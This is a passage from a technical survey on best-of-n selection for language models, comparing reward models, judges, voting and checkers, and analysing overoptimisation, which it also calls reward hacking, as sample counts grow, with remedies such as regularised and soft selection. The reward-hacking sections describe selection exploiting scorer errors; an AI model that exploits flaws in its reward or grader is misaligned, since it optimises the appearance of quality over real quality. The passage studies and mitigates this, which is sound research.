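| Explicit reward model | The prompt and one response | A number | Open-ended requests similar to its training data |
| Process reward model | The prompt and a solution split into steps | A number for each step | Reasoning in several steps |
| Judge that rates singly | The prompt and one response | A rating, such as 7 out of 10 | Open-ended requests with criteria that instructions can describe |
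| Judge that compares pairs | The prompt and two responses | The better response | Responses of similar quality |
| Judge that reads lists | The prompt and all the responses | The best response | A small number of short responses |
| Correctness checker | A response and a test or known answer | Pass or fail | Code, formal constraints and problems with known answers |
| Majority vote | The final answers of all the responses | The most common answer | Questions with short answers |

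An explicit reward model is the simplest of these to use with best-of-$n$. It needs only one pass over each response, and its scores can take any value, so different responses rarely tie. A process reward model's step scores must first be combined, for example by taking the lowest, as in the tests above. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tested a process reward model on 500 mathematics problems, with 8 to 128 samples per problem. On average across six policies from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, this model chose correct solutions more often than the other scorers tested.

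A judge is a general language model instructed to evaluate responses. It needs no preference data, and a developer can change its criteria by editing the instructions. It can also write out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

A checker is the most reliable scorer where one exists. A few lines of code can verify that a response avoids the letter "u", and unit tests can check whether a program gives the expected results, though they can miss errors. Many benchmarks supply known answers, but real users' questions usually come without them.

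### Ratings, pairs and lists

Single ratings are convenient because $n$ responses need only $n$ ratings, but judges use few distinct values. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate responses to 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, with four responses per prompt from different Llama configurations. GPT-5 used only about 20 different numbers on a scale from 0 to 100. In 99% of cases, at least two responses shared the top rating, so chance decided between them.

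Landesberg measured the result by *recovery*, the share of the possible gain over random choice that a scorer achieves:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{quality of the scorer's choice}-\text{quality of a random choice}}{\text{quality of the best response}-\text{quality of a random choice}}.$$

Suppose four responses have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice averages about 0.74, so a perfect scorer would gain about 0.16. A judge that gives all four the same rating gains nothing, so its recovery is zero.

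GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, and it picked the best response 31.6% of the time. The usual check, which correlates its ratings with the reference scores across the whole dataset, gave a more favourable result of 0.47. Much of that correlation came from differences between prompts. For some prompts, every model gave poor responses and GPT-5 rated them all low, which doesn't help in choosing among them. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27.

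Asking the same judge to compare two responses directly worked much better. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison cut the share of ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where the ratings had tied but the reference scores differed, the judge usually chose one response when comparing them directly, and it was right 78.5% of the time.

Those recovery figures are somewhat inflated, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response. Landesberg also found that comparing pairs did not always help in stricter tests with four responses and a limited number of judgements.

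The number of judgements grows quickly with $n$. Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 comparisons. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses a single-elimination tournament instead, which takes 15 matches. Several verifiers vote in each match, and the response with more votes advances.

However, one wrong result can eliminate the best response. With 16 responses, the best one has to win four matches in a row. If it has an 80% chance of winning each match, it wins the tournament only 41% of the time. With a 90% chance per match, it wins 66% of the time. More verifiers can make each match more reliable, but according to the paper, they help less when they make the same mistakes.

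A judge can instead read all the responses together. This takes one call, but the text gets long as $n$ grows. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) shows a judge four responses in shuffled order. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had 32 responses per prompt, which was impractical to show as one list, so they gave judges pairs.

Picking the best of several responses is harder than ranking a pair. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges on the work of research agents, accuracy fell when the judge had to find the verified result among four to seven flawed alternatives instead of comparing it with one. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found the same for ordinary requests for help in *RMB*, where GPT-4o ranked 81.5% of pairs correctly but placed the best response above all the others in only 63.9% of lists.

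Some of this fall is expected because the best response must outscore more alternatives. A scorer that ranks the best response above each alternative 81.5% of the time, with independent errors, would rank it above two alternatives 66% of the time. Pair accuracy therefore overstates how often a scorer will pick the best of many samples.

### Scorers that reason before judging

Judges can become much more accurate when they work through a problem before giving a verdict. Frick and colleagues tested this indirectly by giving the same judges both the AlpacaEval prompt, which requests only a choice of the better response, and the Arena-Hard prompt, which instructs the judge to write its own answer first. Each test pair had one correct and one incorrect response from the same language model.

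| Scorer | MATH | Programming (MBPP-Plus) | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, AlpacaEval prompt | 63% | 52% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5, Arena-Hard prompt | 86% | 54% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini, AlpacaEval prompt | 64% | 52% | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Arena-Hard prompt | 81% | 54% | 63% |
| Athene-RM-70B (explicit reward model) | 79% | 68% | 69% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B (explicit reward model) | 68% | 74% | 64% |

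Writing an answer first helped greatly in mathematics but hardly at all in programming, where a reward model with 8 billion parameters beat both judges. Current judges are much better at programming than these older ones, but the results show that the best scorer for one subject may be a poor choice for another.

Developers can also train a model to reason about quality. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to judge each response against a list of criteria, some general and some written for the particular prompt, before scoring it. Such training usually requires data with an absolute score for every response, but PaTaRM needs only preference pairs. During training, the model writes several judgements of each response in a pair. It receives a reward for each judgement that scores the chosen response above the rejected response's average score, or the rejected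 response below the chosen response's average.

For comparison, Jian and colleagues trained explicit reward models from the same Qwen3 models on the same data, using the Bradley-Terry loss. They used each scorer to choose the best of eight responses. In each cell below, the first figure is for responses by GPT-4o-mini and the second is for those by the weaker Qwen3-4B. MT-Bench scores are out of 10, and the other figures are percentages. InfoBench, like IFEval, tests whether responses follow instructions.

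| Scorer | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | InfoBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 57.93 / 14.21 | 8.81 / 7.04 | 88.55 / 84.06 | 78.74 / 66.54 |
| Bradley-Terry, 8B | 59.88 / 14.66 | 9.07 / 7.06 | 89.42 / 84.20 | 80.41 / 76.52 |
| PaTaRM, 8B | 59.94 / 19.99 | 9.13 / 7.58 | 89.86 / 87.05 | 79.85 / 78.56 |
| Bradley-Terry, 14B | 60.31 / 15.65 | 9.09 / 7.72 | 89.57 / 85.80 | 80.59 / 75.42 |
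| PaTaRM, 14B | 61.18 / 20.30 | 9.16 / 7.59 | 90.58 / 87.83 | 81.15 / 78.56 |

PaTaRM made better selections in 14 of these 16 comparisons. In one of the two exceptions, on IFEval, the difference was three prompts out of 541. PaTaRM's lead was small with GPT-4o-mini, where no scorer improved on random choice by more than about 3 points, and larger with Qwen3-4B.

With Qwen3-4B, the smaller Bradley-Terry model raised the IFEval score by 10 points over random choice but barely changed the AlpacaEval win rate. Its scores apparently identified responses that met explicit instructions but not those that were better overall. GPT-4.1 judged the AlpacaEval comparisons, so part of PaTaRM's advantage there may come from scoring responses as another language model would.

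*C2* (2026) also adds written criteria to a scorer that reasons, and compares it with a reasoning reward model trained from the same Qwen3-8B model. Both scorers chose among responses to GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. C2's selections were correct 43.9%, 46.5% and 47.5% of the time with 4, 8 and 16 samples, against 41.4%, 43.4% and 44.4% for the other scorer. C2 led by only five or six questions at each number of samples. Both scorers improved by 3 to 4 points from 4 samples to 16.

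### Majority voting

Majority voting works because correct solutions reach the same answer, while mistakes often lead to different ones. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10% of the time, a vote among many samples will almost always be right. But if it gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to pick that answer.

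Voting also requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It can't choose among essays.

A reward-weighted vote adds up the scores of all the responses that share an answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Suppose three responses give the answer 12, with scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and a fourth gives 15 with a score of 0.7. Best-of-4 returns 15, but the weighted vote returns 12 because that answer's scores total 0.8.

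Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared these methods at several values of $n$. They trained their scorer on experts' worked solutions, without preference labels. The good examples were the expert solutions and any policy solutions that reached the same answer. The bad examples were policy solutions that reached a different answer and expert solutions with errors inserted. Different versions of the scorer scored only the final token, one token in every 15, or every token.

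The first test used policies trained with this reward. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 solutions beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings (three language models, three datasets and the three versions of the scorer). The median gain was 2.5 percentage points. The largest, 17.4 points, was for a policy that training had damaged. It solved only 38.4% of GSM8K problems, compared with 70.1% for the same model after ordinary fine-tuning on the expert solutions. Many of the smaller gains are within the margin of error, but gains in nearly every setting are unlikely to be due to chance.

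The second test used solutions from ordinary fine-tuned models and added two selection methods that need no reward: majority voting and picking the solution with the highest log-probability. The table averages the results over the three language models, the three versions of the scorer, and two datasets, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro (a broad set of multiple-choice questions). Each figure is the gain in percentage points over choosing a solution at random.

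| $n$ | Highest log-probability | Majority vote | Highest reward | Reward-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| 16 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 |

With two samples, an ordinary vote can only agree or tie, so a scorer is needed to break a tie. Picking the response with the highest reward works better than the ordinary vote with two or three samples, but worse with five. The reward-weighted vote performs as well as picking the highest reward with two samples, and better than both other methods with three or more.

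The likely reason is that one wrong solution with an unusually high score can spoil the choice when the highest reward is picked, whereas a vote uses every sample. By $n=16$, weighting the votes adds less than a point on average to the ordinary vote, and most of the benefit comes from agreement between solutions. The results vary, though, and for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, two of the three scorers beat the ordinary vote even with 16 samples.

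Log-probability was a weak guide throughout, which fits the earlier finding that a policy's probabilities are a poor basis for choosing among its own samples.

The scorers also worked outside their training setting. Fanconi and colleagues used scorers built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B to choose among solutions by Qwen2.5-7B, often on a different dataset from the one used in training. All 18 combinations beat random choice, by 1.9 to 13.0 points.

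### Benchmark accuracy and selection quality

Running a full best-of-$n$ experiment for every available scorer takes a lot of compute, so developers often choose one by its score on a benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) designed *RewardBench 2* with this use in mind. Most of its 1,865 prompts come from real users and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. In all but one section, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the scorer has to rank the correct one first. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

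The special section, Ties, covers questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A scorer does well if it ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the differences among the correct answers. If "red" scores 2.0, "green" 1.8 and "brown" 0.2, the scorer passes. If it gave "red" 5.0 and "green" 1.0, it would still rank both above "brown", but it would strongly favour "red" over "green" for no reason. This does little harm in best-of-$n$, since either answer is fine, but in reinforcement learning it would train the policy always to say "red".

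The table shows some of the paper's leading scores as percentages. For judges, Malik and colleagues tried both rating responses one at a time and choosing from the full list, and reported the better result.

| Scorer | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (explicit) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
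| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b (judge) | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (explicit) | 73.1 | 69.9 | 42.5 | 62.8 | 93.3 | 96.2 | 74.1 |

The judges in the table date from 2025, and newer ones probably score higher. Explicit reward models have improved quickly, as the newer of the two Skywork models scores 11 points higher than the older one at the same size.

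All five scorers do worst on precise instruction following, which tests constraints such as avoiding a particular letter. A short program can check these constraints, so a developer could discard the responses that break them and let the scorer choose among the rest. This is harder for maths and factuality, because users' questions rarely come with a known answer.

#### How well the benchmark predicts selection

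Malik and colleagues tested whether these scores predict selection quality by using 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from Tülu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned model that had not yet had preference training. The prompts came from seven benchmarks covering subjects including maths, programming, factual questions and chat. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of its selections. The factuality section was the best single predictor, and the maths section predicted results on maths and programming especially well. The Focus and Ties sections were weaker predictors.

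Despite the correlation of 0.87, the benchmark is better at ruling out poor scorers than at choosing between good ones. Malik and colleagues list both scores for 17 of the reward models. The correlation across those 17 is 0.92, but it falls to 0.66 without three deliberately bad models trained on reversed labels.

The effect of the scorer also depends on the policy. Malik and colleagues first tried stronger policies, but these answered so many questions correctly that the choice of scorer made less difference. A scorer with a high benchmark score may therefore bring little gain when the policy is already good at the task.

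Other results show that a scorer can rank higher on a benchmark but make worse selections. On the original RewardBench, Jian and colleagues' Bradley-Terry models beat PaTaRM by 86.3% to 84.3% at the smaller size and 89.9% to 87.2% at the larger, yet they mostly made worse selections. On RM-Bench, which controls for style, PaTaRM scored 8 to 9 points higher, consistent with its mostly better selections. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which covers questions about images, the scorer best at choosing among 16 answers was the worst of the recent versions on two reward benchmarks.

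A scorer that selects well may be a poor choice for training. Of the 17 reward models, three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct made the best selections. When Malik and colleagues used these three to train Tülu 3 8B SFT with PPO, the resulting policies averaged 54.5% to 56.4% on a set of standard tasks, compared with about 60% for policies trained with reward models built from Tülu. Best-of-$n$ did not require the scorer to be built from the same model as the policy.

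Benchmarks also cover only some kinds of response. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) extends the best-of-$n$ test to long research reports, because a scorer that works well on short chat responses may not work well on these. The most direct check is to sample several responses to each of a set of prompts from the intended use, label their quality, and measure the scorer's recovery. Landesberg recommends reporting recovery together with the share of ties and the correlation within prompts, since a scorer can correlate well with quality across the whole dataset and still barely improve on random choice.

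## How selection fails as the number of samples grows

As $n$ grows, the selected response's score keeps rising, but its true quality can stop rising or even fall because real scorers are imperfect. This is *overoptimisation*, which many papers call reward hacking. With a perfect scorer, drawing more samples would never lower the selected response's quality. Most of the tests in the previous section stopped at 16 samples, where the problem is often still small.

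### Why the highest score tends to be too high

A score is the response's true quality plus an error. A response can rank first because it is good or because its error is large and positive, and usually both contribute. So even a scorer that is right on average will tend to overrate the responses it ranks first. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

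If quality and error are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, on average half of the selected response's score is quality and half is error.

In the next case, the scorer also makes a rare, large error. One response in 1,000 has a feature that gives it an enormous score, although its quality is only average. The table shows averages for the selected response.

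| Samples | Score, ordinary errors only | Quality, ordinary errors only | Quality, with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With ordinary scoring errors, quality levels off as the number of samples grows but never falls. With rare large errors, it peaks between 100 and 200 samples and then drops back to the level of a random choice. Ten samples include an overrated response 1% of the time, but 1,000 samples include one 63% of the time, and that response always gets the highest score. If the overrated responses were worse than average, selecting from very many samples would give worse results than choosing at random.

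A benchmark of response pairs would hardly detect this fault, because only about 0.2% of random pairs contain an overrated response.

### The 2022 scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes under heavy selection. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained explicit reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these pairs. Finally, they selected responses with the smaller models and graded the selections with the large one.

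They found that the true reward under best-of-$n$ followed a simple curve. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gain over a single sample is

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d).$$

The coefficient $a$ describes how fast selection helps at first, and $b$ how fast scoring errors undo the gain. The curve peaks at $d=a/2b$, where the gain is $a^2/4b$.

With the invented values $a=1$ and $b=0.3$, the gain peaks at about 43 samples. Halving $b$ doubles the maximum gain. It also moves the peak to about 180,000 samples, because the divergence of best-of-$n$ grows only with the logarithm of $n$. A moderately better scorer can therefore make overoptimisation irrelevant at any practical $n$.

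Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. They also varied the scorer and the policy:

- Larger scorers had a smaller $b$, so they withstood more selection.
- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size were little better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the true reward and reduced overoptimisation.
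- Training four times on the same comparisons did not help, but training once on four times as many did.
- A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

Random noise alone is unlikely to explain the fall in true reward. Gao and colleagues prove that if quality and the scorer's error are independent and each follows a bell curve, expected quality always rises with the score, as it does in the table's third column. They suspect instead that strong selection finds responses unlike the scorer's training data. For example, a scorer trained on data in which longer answers were better may also give high scores to answers that are far too long.

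The stand-in for true quality was itself a reward model, so it may share some errors with the smaller models. If it does, the experiment would understate the problem.

### What later work changed

The 2022 study found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gain from any method of selection or training is at most

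$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $K$ is the KL divergence from the original policy, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. For best-of-$n$, $K$ is roughly $\log n-1$. Once $n$ is several times $pM$, the training data determine the limit, and more samples cannot raise it.

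The formula gives an upper limit but does not itself predict a decline. It also assumes that the qualities of different responses are independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. Real scorers, however, generalise to similar responses.

The experiments still fit the predicted shape well. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the measure of true quality, and trained scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. They tried values of $n$ up to 8,192 and recorded the peak true reward for each scorer. For the smallest scorers, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but the returns to data clearly diminish. Going from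 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 11%.

Khalaf and colleagues state in their Theorem 1 that as $n$ grows, the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. In the second case, it can rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

The theorem is too broad as stated, because it allows any bounded true reward. Suppose that, ranked by score, the bottom half of responses are worthless, the next 49% are good, the next 0.999% are worthless and the top 0.001% are good. Best-of-$n$ then returns a good response about 90% of the time with 10 samples, 1% with 1,000 and almost 100% with a million, so its success rate rises, then falls, then rises again as $n$ grows. The theorem needs a further condition, such as that true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises.

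### Coverage and hidden errors

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse when selection can succeed with an imperfect scorer. One requirement is *coverage*, meaning that the sampling model $\pi$ must produce good responses often enough. Let $\bar\pi$ be a better policy that selection tries to match. Its coverage coefficient is

$$C=\mathbb E_{y\sim\bar\pi}\left[\frac{\bar\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right],$$

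and a lower value means better coverage. For example, if $\bar\pi$ gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the sampling model does, then $C$ is 1 divided by the model's chance of being correct. A model that is right 5% of the time has $C=20$.

The other requirement is an accurate scorer. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the average squared error of the scores over the sampling model's responses, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Once $n$ is large enough compared with $C$, the expected shortfall of best-of-$n$ relative to $\bar\pi$ is at most a constant times

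$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The left-hand term shrinks as more samples make a good response more likely to appear. The right-hand term grows because selection can pick out rare, large errors that barely affect the average. For example, an average squared error of 0.0001 could come from an error of 1 on one response in 10,000. With 10,000 samples, at least one such response appears 63% of the time.

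With $C=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, and ignoring constants and the logarithm, the bound is 0.30 at 100 samples, 0.24 at 250 and 1.00 at 10,000. These are worst-case guarantees rather than predictions, but Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-$n$ gets worse at about this rate.

Even with the best choice of $n$, the shortfall of best-of-$n$ scales with $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ in the worst case, while that of the best possible method scales with $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, these terms are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring other factors. The number of samples must be large enough to find good responses but small enough to limit exposure to errors.

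#### Regularised selection

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives the second job to a separate constant $\beta$. It gives each sampled response a weight of

$$w(y)=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\hat r$ is the explicit scorer's output and the method sets $\lambda$ so that the weights average 1. It then goes through the samples and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, returning the first one it accepts.

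Suppose four responses score 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, and $\beta=0.25$. Then $\lambda=0.25$ and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3. The best-scoring response is three times as likely to be chosen as the one scoring 0.5, whereas best-of-4 would always return the best-scoring response. A larger $\beta$ makes the probabilities more even.

The weights limit how much selection can multiply any response's probability, however many samples the method draws. With best-of-$n$, that multiple can be as large as $n$. Huang and colleagues prove that for a fixed $\beta$, the method's guarantee does not deteriorate as $n$ grows. With the right $\beta$, the guarantee also has the best possible dependence on $\varepsilon$. That $\beta$ depends on the coverage and the scorer's error, so it requires tuning.

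The table shows the percentage change in accuracy, relative to Phi-3-Mini without selection, for a budget of 8,192 samples. Each cell gives the result for plain best-of-$n$ first and the regularised method second.

| Scorer | GSM8K | MMLU, maths and chemistry | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 / 0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | 3.3 / 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | 4.1 / 5.6 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 15.4 / 18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | 12.1 / 12.0 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 41.7 / 41.5 |
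| ArmoRM, 7B | 13.1 / 12.4 | 16.2 / 21.1 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

The regularised method is ahead in 8 of 12 cases, but many of the differences are within the margin of error. The clearest gain is with the weakest scorer on GSM8K. With Llama-RM, plain best-of-$n$ does just as well even at 8,192 samples. The comparison also favours the regularised method, because Huang and colleagues report its results at the best $\beta$ but did not choose the best $n$ for best-of-$n$.

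They suspect the differences are small because of the tasks. When answers are either right or wrong, their theory predicts that best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $n$ is already close to optimal. The advantage over best-of-$n$ might be larger on tasks with finer differences in quality, such as judging whole proofs.

### When no response is acceptable

Selection can also fail when the scorer ranks every response correctly, because all the responses may be bad, even in a sample of 32. An explicit reward model trained on pairs of responses cannot reliably detect this, because the zero point of its scores is arbitrary, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*.

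Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add an *outside option* to the training data. The judge sees several responses and may reject them all. Fixing the score of rejection at zero, they model the probability of choosing response $i$ as

$$\frac{e^{r_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{r_j}}.$$

The judge rejects both responses 67% of the time if they score −1 and −2, but only 1% of the time if they score 4 and 3. Ordinary pairwise data would look the same in both cases, because the judge would prefer the first response 73% of the time in each.

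A positive score means that the response is probably acceptable, but more samples give the scorer more chances to be wrong. If each bad response has a 5% chance of wrongly scoring above zero, at least one of 32 bad responses will do so 81% of the time.

To counter this, Rho and Lee raise the acceptance threshold as the number of samples grows. They set it using prompts for which the policy rarely writes anything acceptable, so that the chance of accepting a response to such a prompt stays about the same as with one sample. In their experiment, the threshold rises from 0.26 for 4 samples to 0.75 for 32. The policy generates responses in batches and stops as soon as a response passes. If none does, the system can decline to answer or hand the request to a person.

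They tested this with a model of 270 million parameters that continues film reviews. They used a sentiment classifier as the judge and counted positive reviews as acceptable. Under plain best-of-$n$, the scorer accepted 104 unacceptable responses with one sample and 210 with 32, although average quality improved. The table compares plain best-of-32 with two versions of their method, each using up to two batches of 16.

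| Method | Unacceptable responses accepted | Acceptable responses rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain best-of-32 | 210 | 74 | 7.98 s |
| Raised threshold | 63 | 548 | – |
| Threshold of zero | 225 | 73 | 6.16 s |

The raised threshold reduced false acceptances by 70%, and the threshold of zero made generation more than 22% faster, but no single setting did both. The threshold of zero accepted slightly more bad responses than plain best-of-32.

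The stricter version was more reliable, but it also rejected about a third of the acceptable responses, compared with 5% for plain best-of-32. That may suit a system that can refer a customer to a person, but not one that must always answer. The baseline used a threshold of zero, so the reduction in false acceptances probably comes from the stricter threshold rather than from sampling in batches. The task is also much simpler than judging general helpfulness, and nobody had to label the outside option by hand.

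### Other remedies

A developer can train an ensemble of scorers and use their average or lowest score, so that a bad response has to score well on more than one of them to be chosen. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that this helps with both best-of-$n$ and PPO. A later study, cited in *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Combining scorers would not remove errors that they all share.

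Yu and colleagues consider Huang and colleagues' method too conservative, because it restrains selection without checking whether the scorer is likely to overrate a particular response. They train a small network on typical responses to predict the reward model's hidden representations. When the network predicts badly, the response is probably unusual, so they subtract a penalty from its score.

With the OASST reward model on GSM8K, plain best-of-$n$ peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was 81.1% at 512 samples. On the harder BigBench-Hard tasks, plain selection fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, and selection with the penalty fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response worked best there, ending at 22.1%. The reward model did very badly on these tasks, though OASST is small and old.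 Preferring familiar responses could discard good but unusual answers.

Soft best-of-$n$ chooses response $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s_i}$, where $s_i$ is the response's score and $\lambda$ here controls how strongly selection favours high scores. At $\lambda=0$ the choice is random, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-$n$. In an artificial test, Khalaf and colleagues made the scorer misleading for the top 5% of responses. With about 50 or more samples and a well-chosen $\lambda$, soft best-of-$n$ achieved a true reward 10% higher than ordinary best-of-$n$.

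Softening the choice helped less in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a November 2026 study of models that control robots. With 75 candidate actions, the improvement was modest, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error.

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer samples. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm finds a suitable $n$ or $\lambda$ using a set of responses with both the scorer's ratings and trusted ratings. The trusted ratings can come from a stronger but more expensive judge, and the developer needs them only once. But a single limit is a compromise, because coverage and scoring errors vary between prompts.

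### The implicit reward at large n

Published tests of selection by the implicit reward seem to use far fewer samples than the number at which explicit reward models fail most clearly. DICE chose among 16 responses, and Yuan and colleagues chose among up to 64 solutions in their mathematics tests. The DPO scorer's average accuracy in the mathematics tests was about 49% with 4 or 16 solutions and still rising at 64, where it reached 52.7%. This is weak evidence of how accurate it would be with thousands of solutions.

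Overoptimisation also occurs in DPO training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the win rates of policies trained with DPO and related methods follow the same kind of curve against KL divergence that the 2022 study found for reinforcement learning. This result is about the responses the trained policies write, not how well their implicit rewards choose among samples. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that DPO policies overoptimise because they overfit their training pairs, whereas reinforcement learning does so by exploiting a reward model's errors on new responses. Using the implicit reward for best-of-$n$ removes much of that difference, because the implicit reward then has to score new responses too.

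Unlike ordinary explicit scores, the implicit reward has a guaranteed limit on how often it can be very large when responses are sampled from the reference model. Since $e^{\hat r_\theta/\beta}$ averages 1 over these responses, the chance that one scores at least $t$ is at most $e^{-t/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$, at most one response in 22,000 can score 1 or more. However, best-of-$n$ uses only the order of the scores, so a bad response can still win with a moderate score.

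Likelihood displacement and the length bias that DICE already had to correct at $n=16$ are also among the reasons to expect trouble. A direct test would train both kinds of scorer from the same model on the same pairs, use them to choose from the same few thousand responses per prompt, and have a trusted judge grade the selections.

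## Quality and cost compared

A developer with a reference model and a set of preference pairs can produce responses in four ways:

- train the model with DPO and return one sample from it;
- leave the reference model untrained and use best-of-$n$ with an explicit scorer;
- train with DPO, then use best-of-$n$ on the trained model's samples with an explicit scorer;
- do the same, but let the DPO model's own implicit reward choose.

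### One DPO sample against best-of-n

In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues compared a single DPO sample with best-of-$n$, which uses an explicit reward model trained on the preference data to choose among $n$ samples from the reference model. In their dialogue test with Pythia-2.8B, the win rate of best-of-$n$ levelled off between 64 and 128 samples, the most they tried. One DPO sample did about as well as the best of 128, or better.

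In Reddit summarisation with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, DPO's best win rate against human-written summaries was about 61%, higher than the best result for best-of-$n$. DPO reached that rate at a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always chooses the most probable next token. Best-of-$n$ can't use that setting because all $n$ responses would be identical. A developer who wants to choose among a DPO model's responses therefore has to raise the temperature, which may make the average response worse.

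These results are from 2023, and the plateau may be due more to the scorer than to sampling. A more accurate reward model might have kept finding better responses beyond 128 samples. GPT-4 judged the comparisons and agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but it made some odd mistakes. When asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model answered nine and then rambled, but GPT-4 preferred the dataset's response of 11 because it judged that answer to be accurate.

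### Win rate and drift

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, compared the two approaches by how far each moves from the reference model to reach a given win rate. In theory, both reweight the reference model's responses by an increasing function of reward:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;f\big(r(x,y)\big)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

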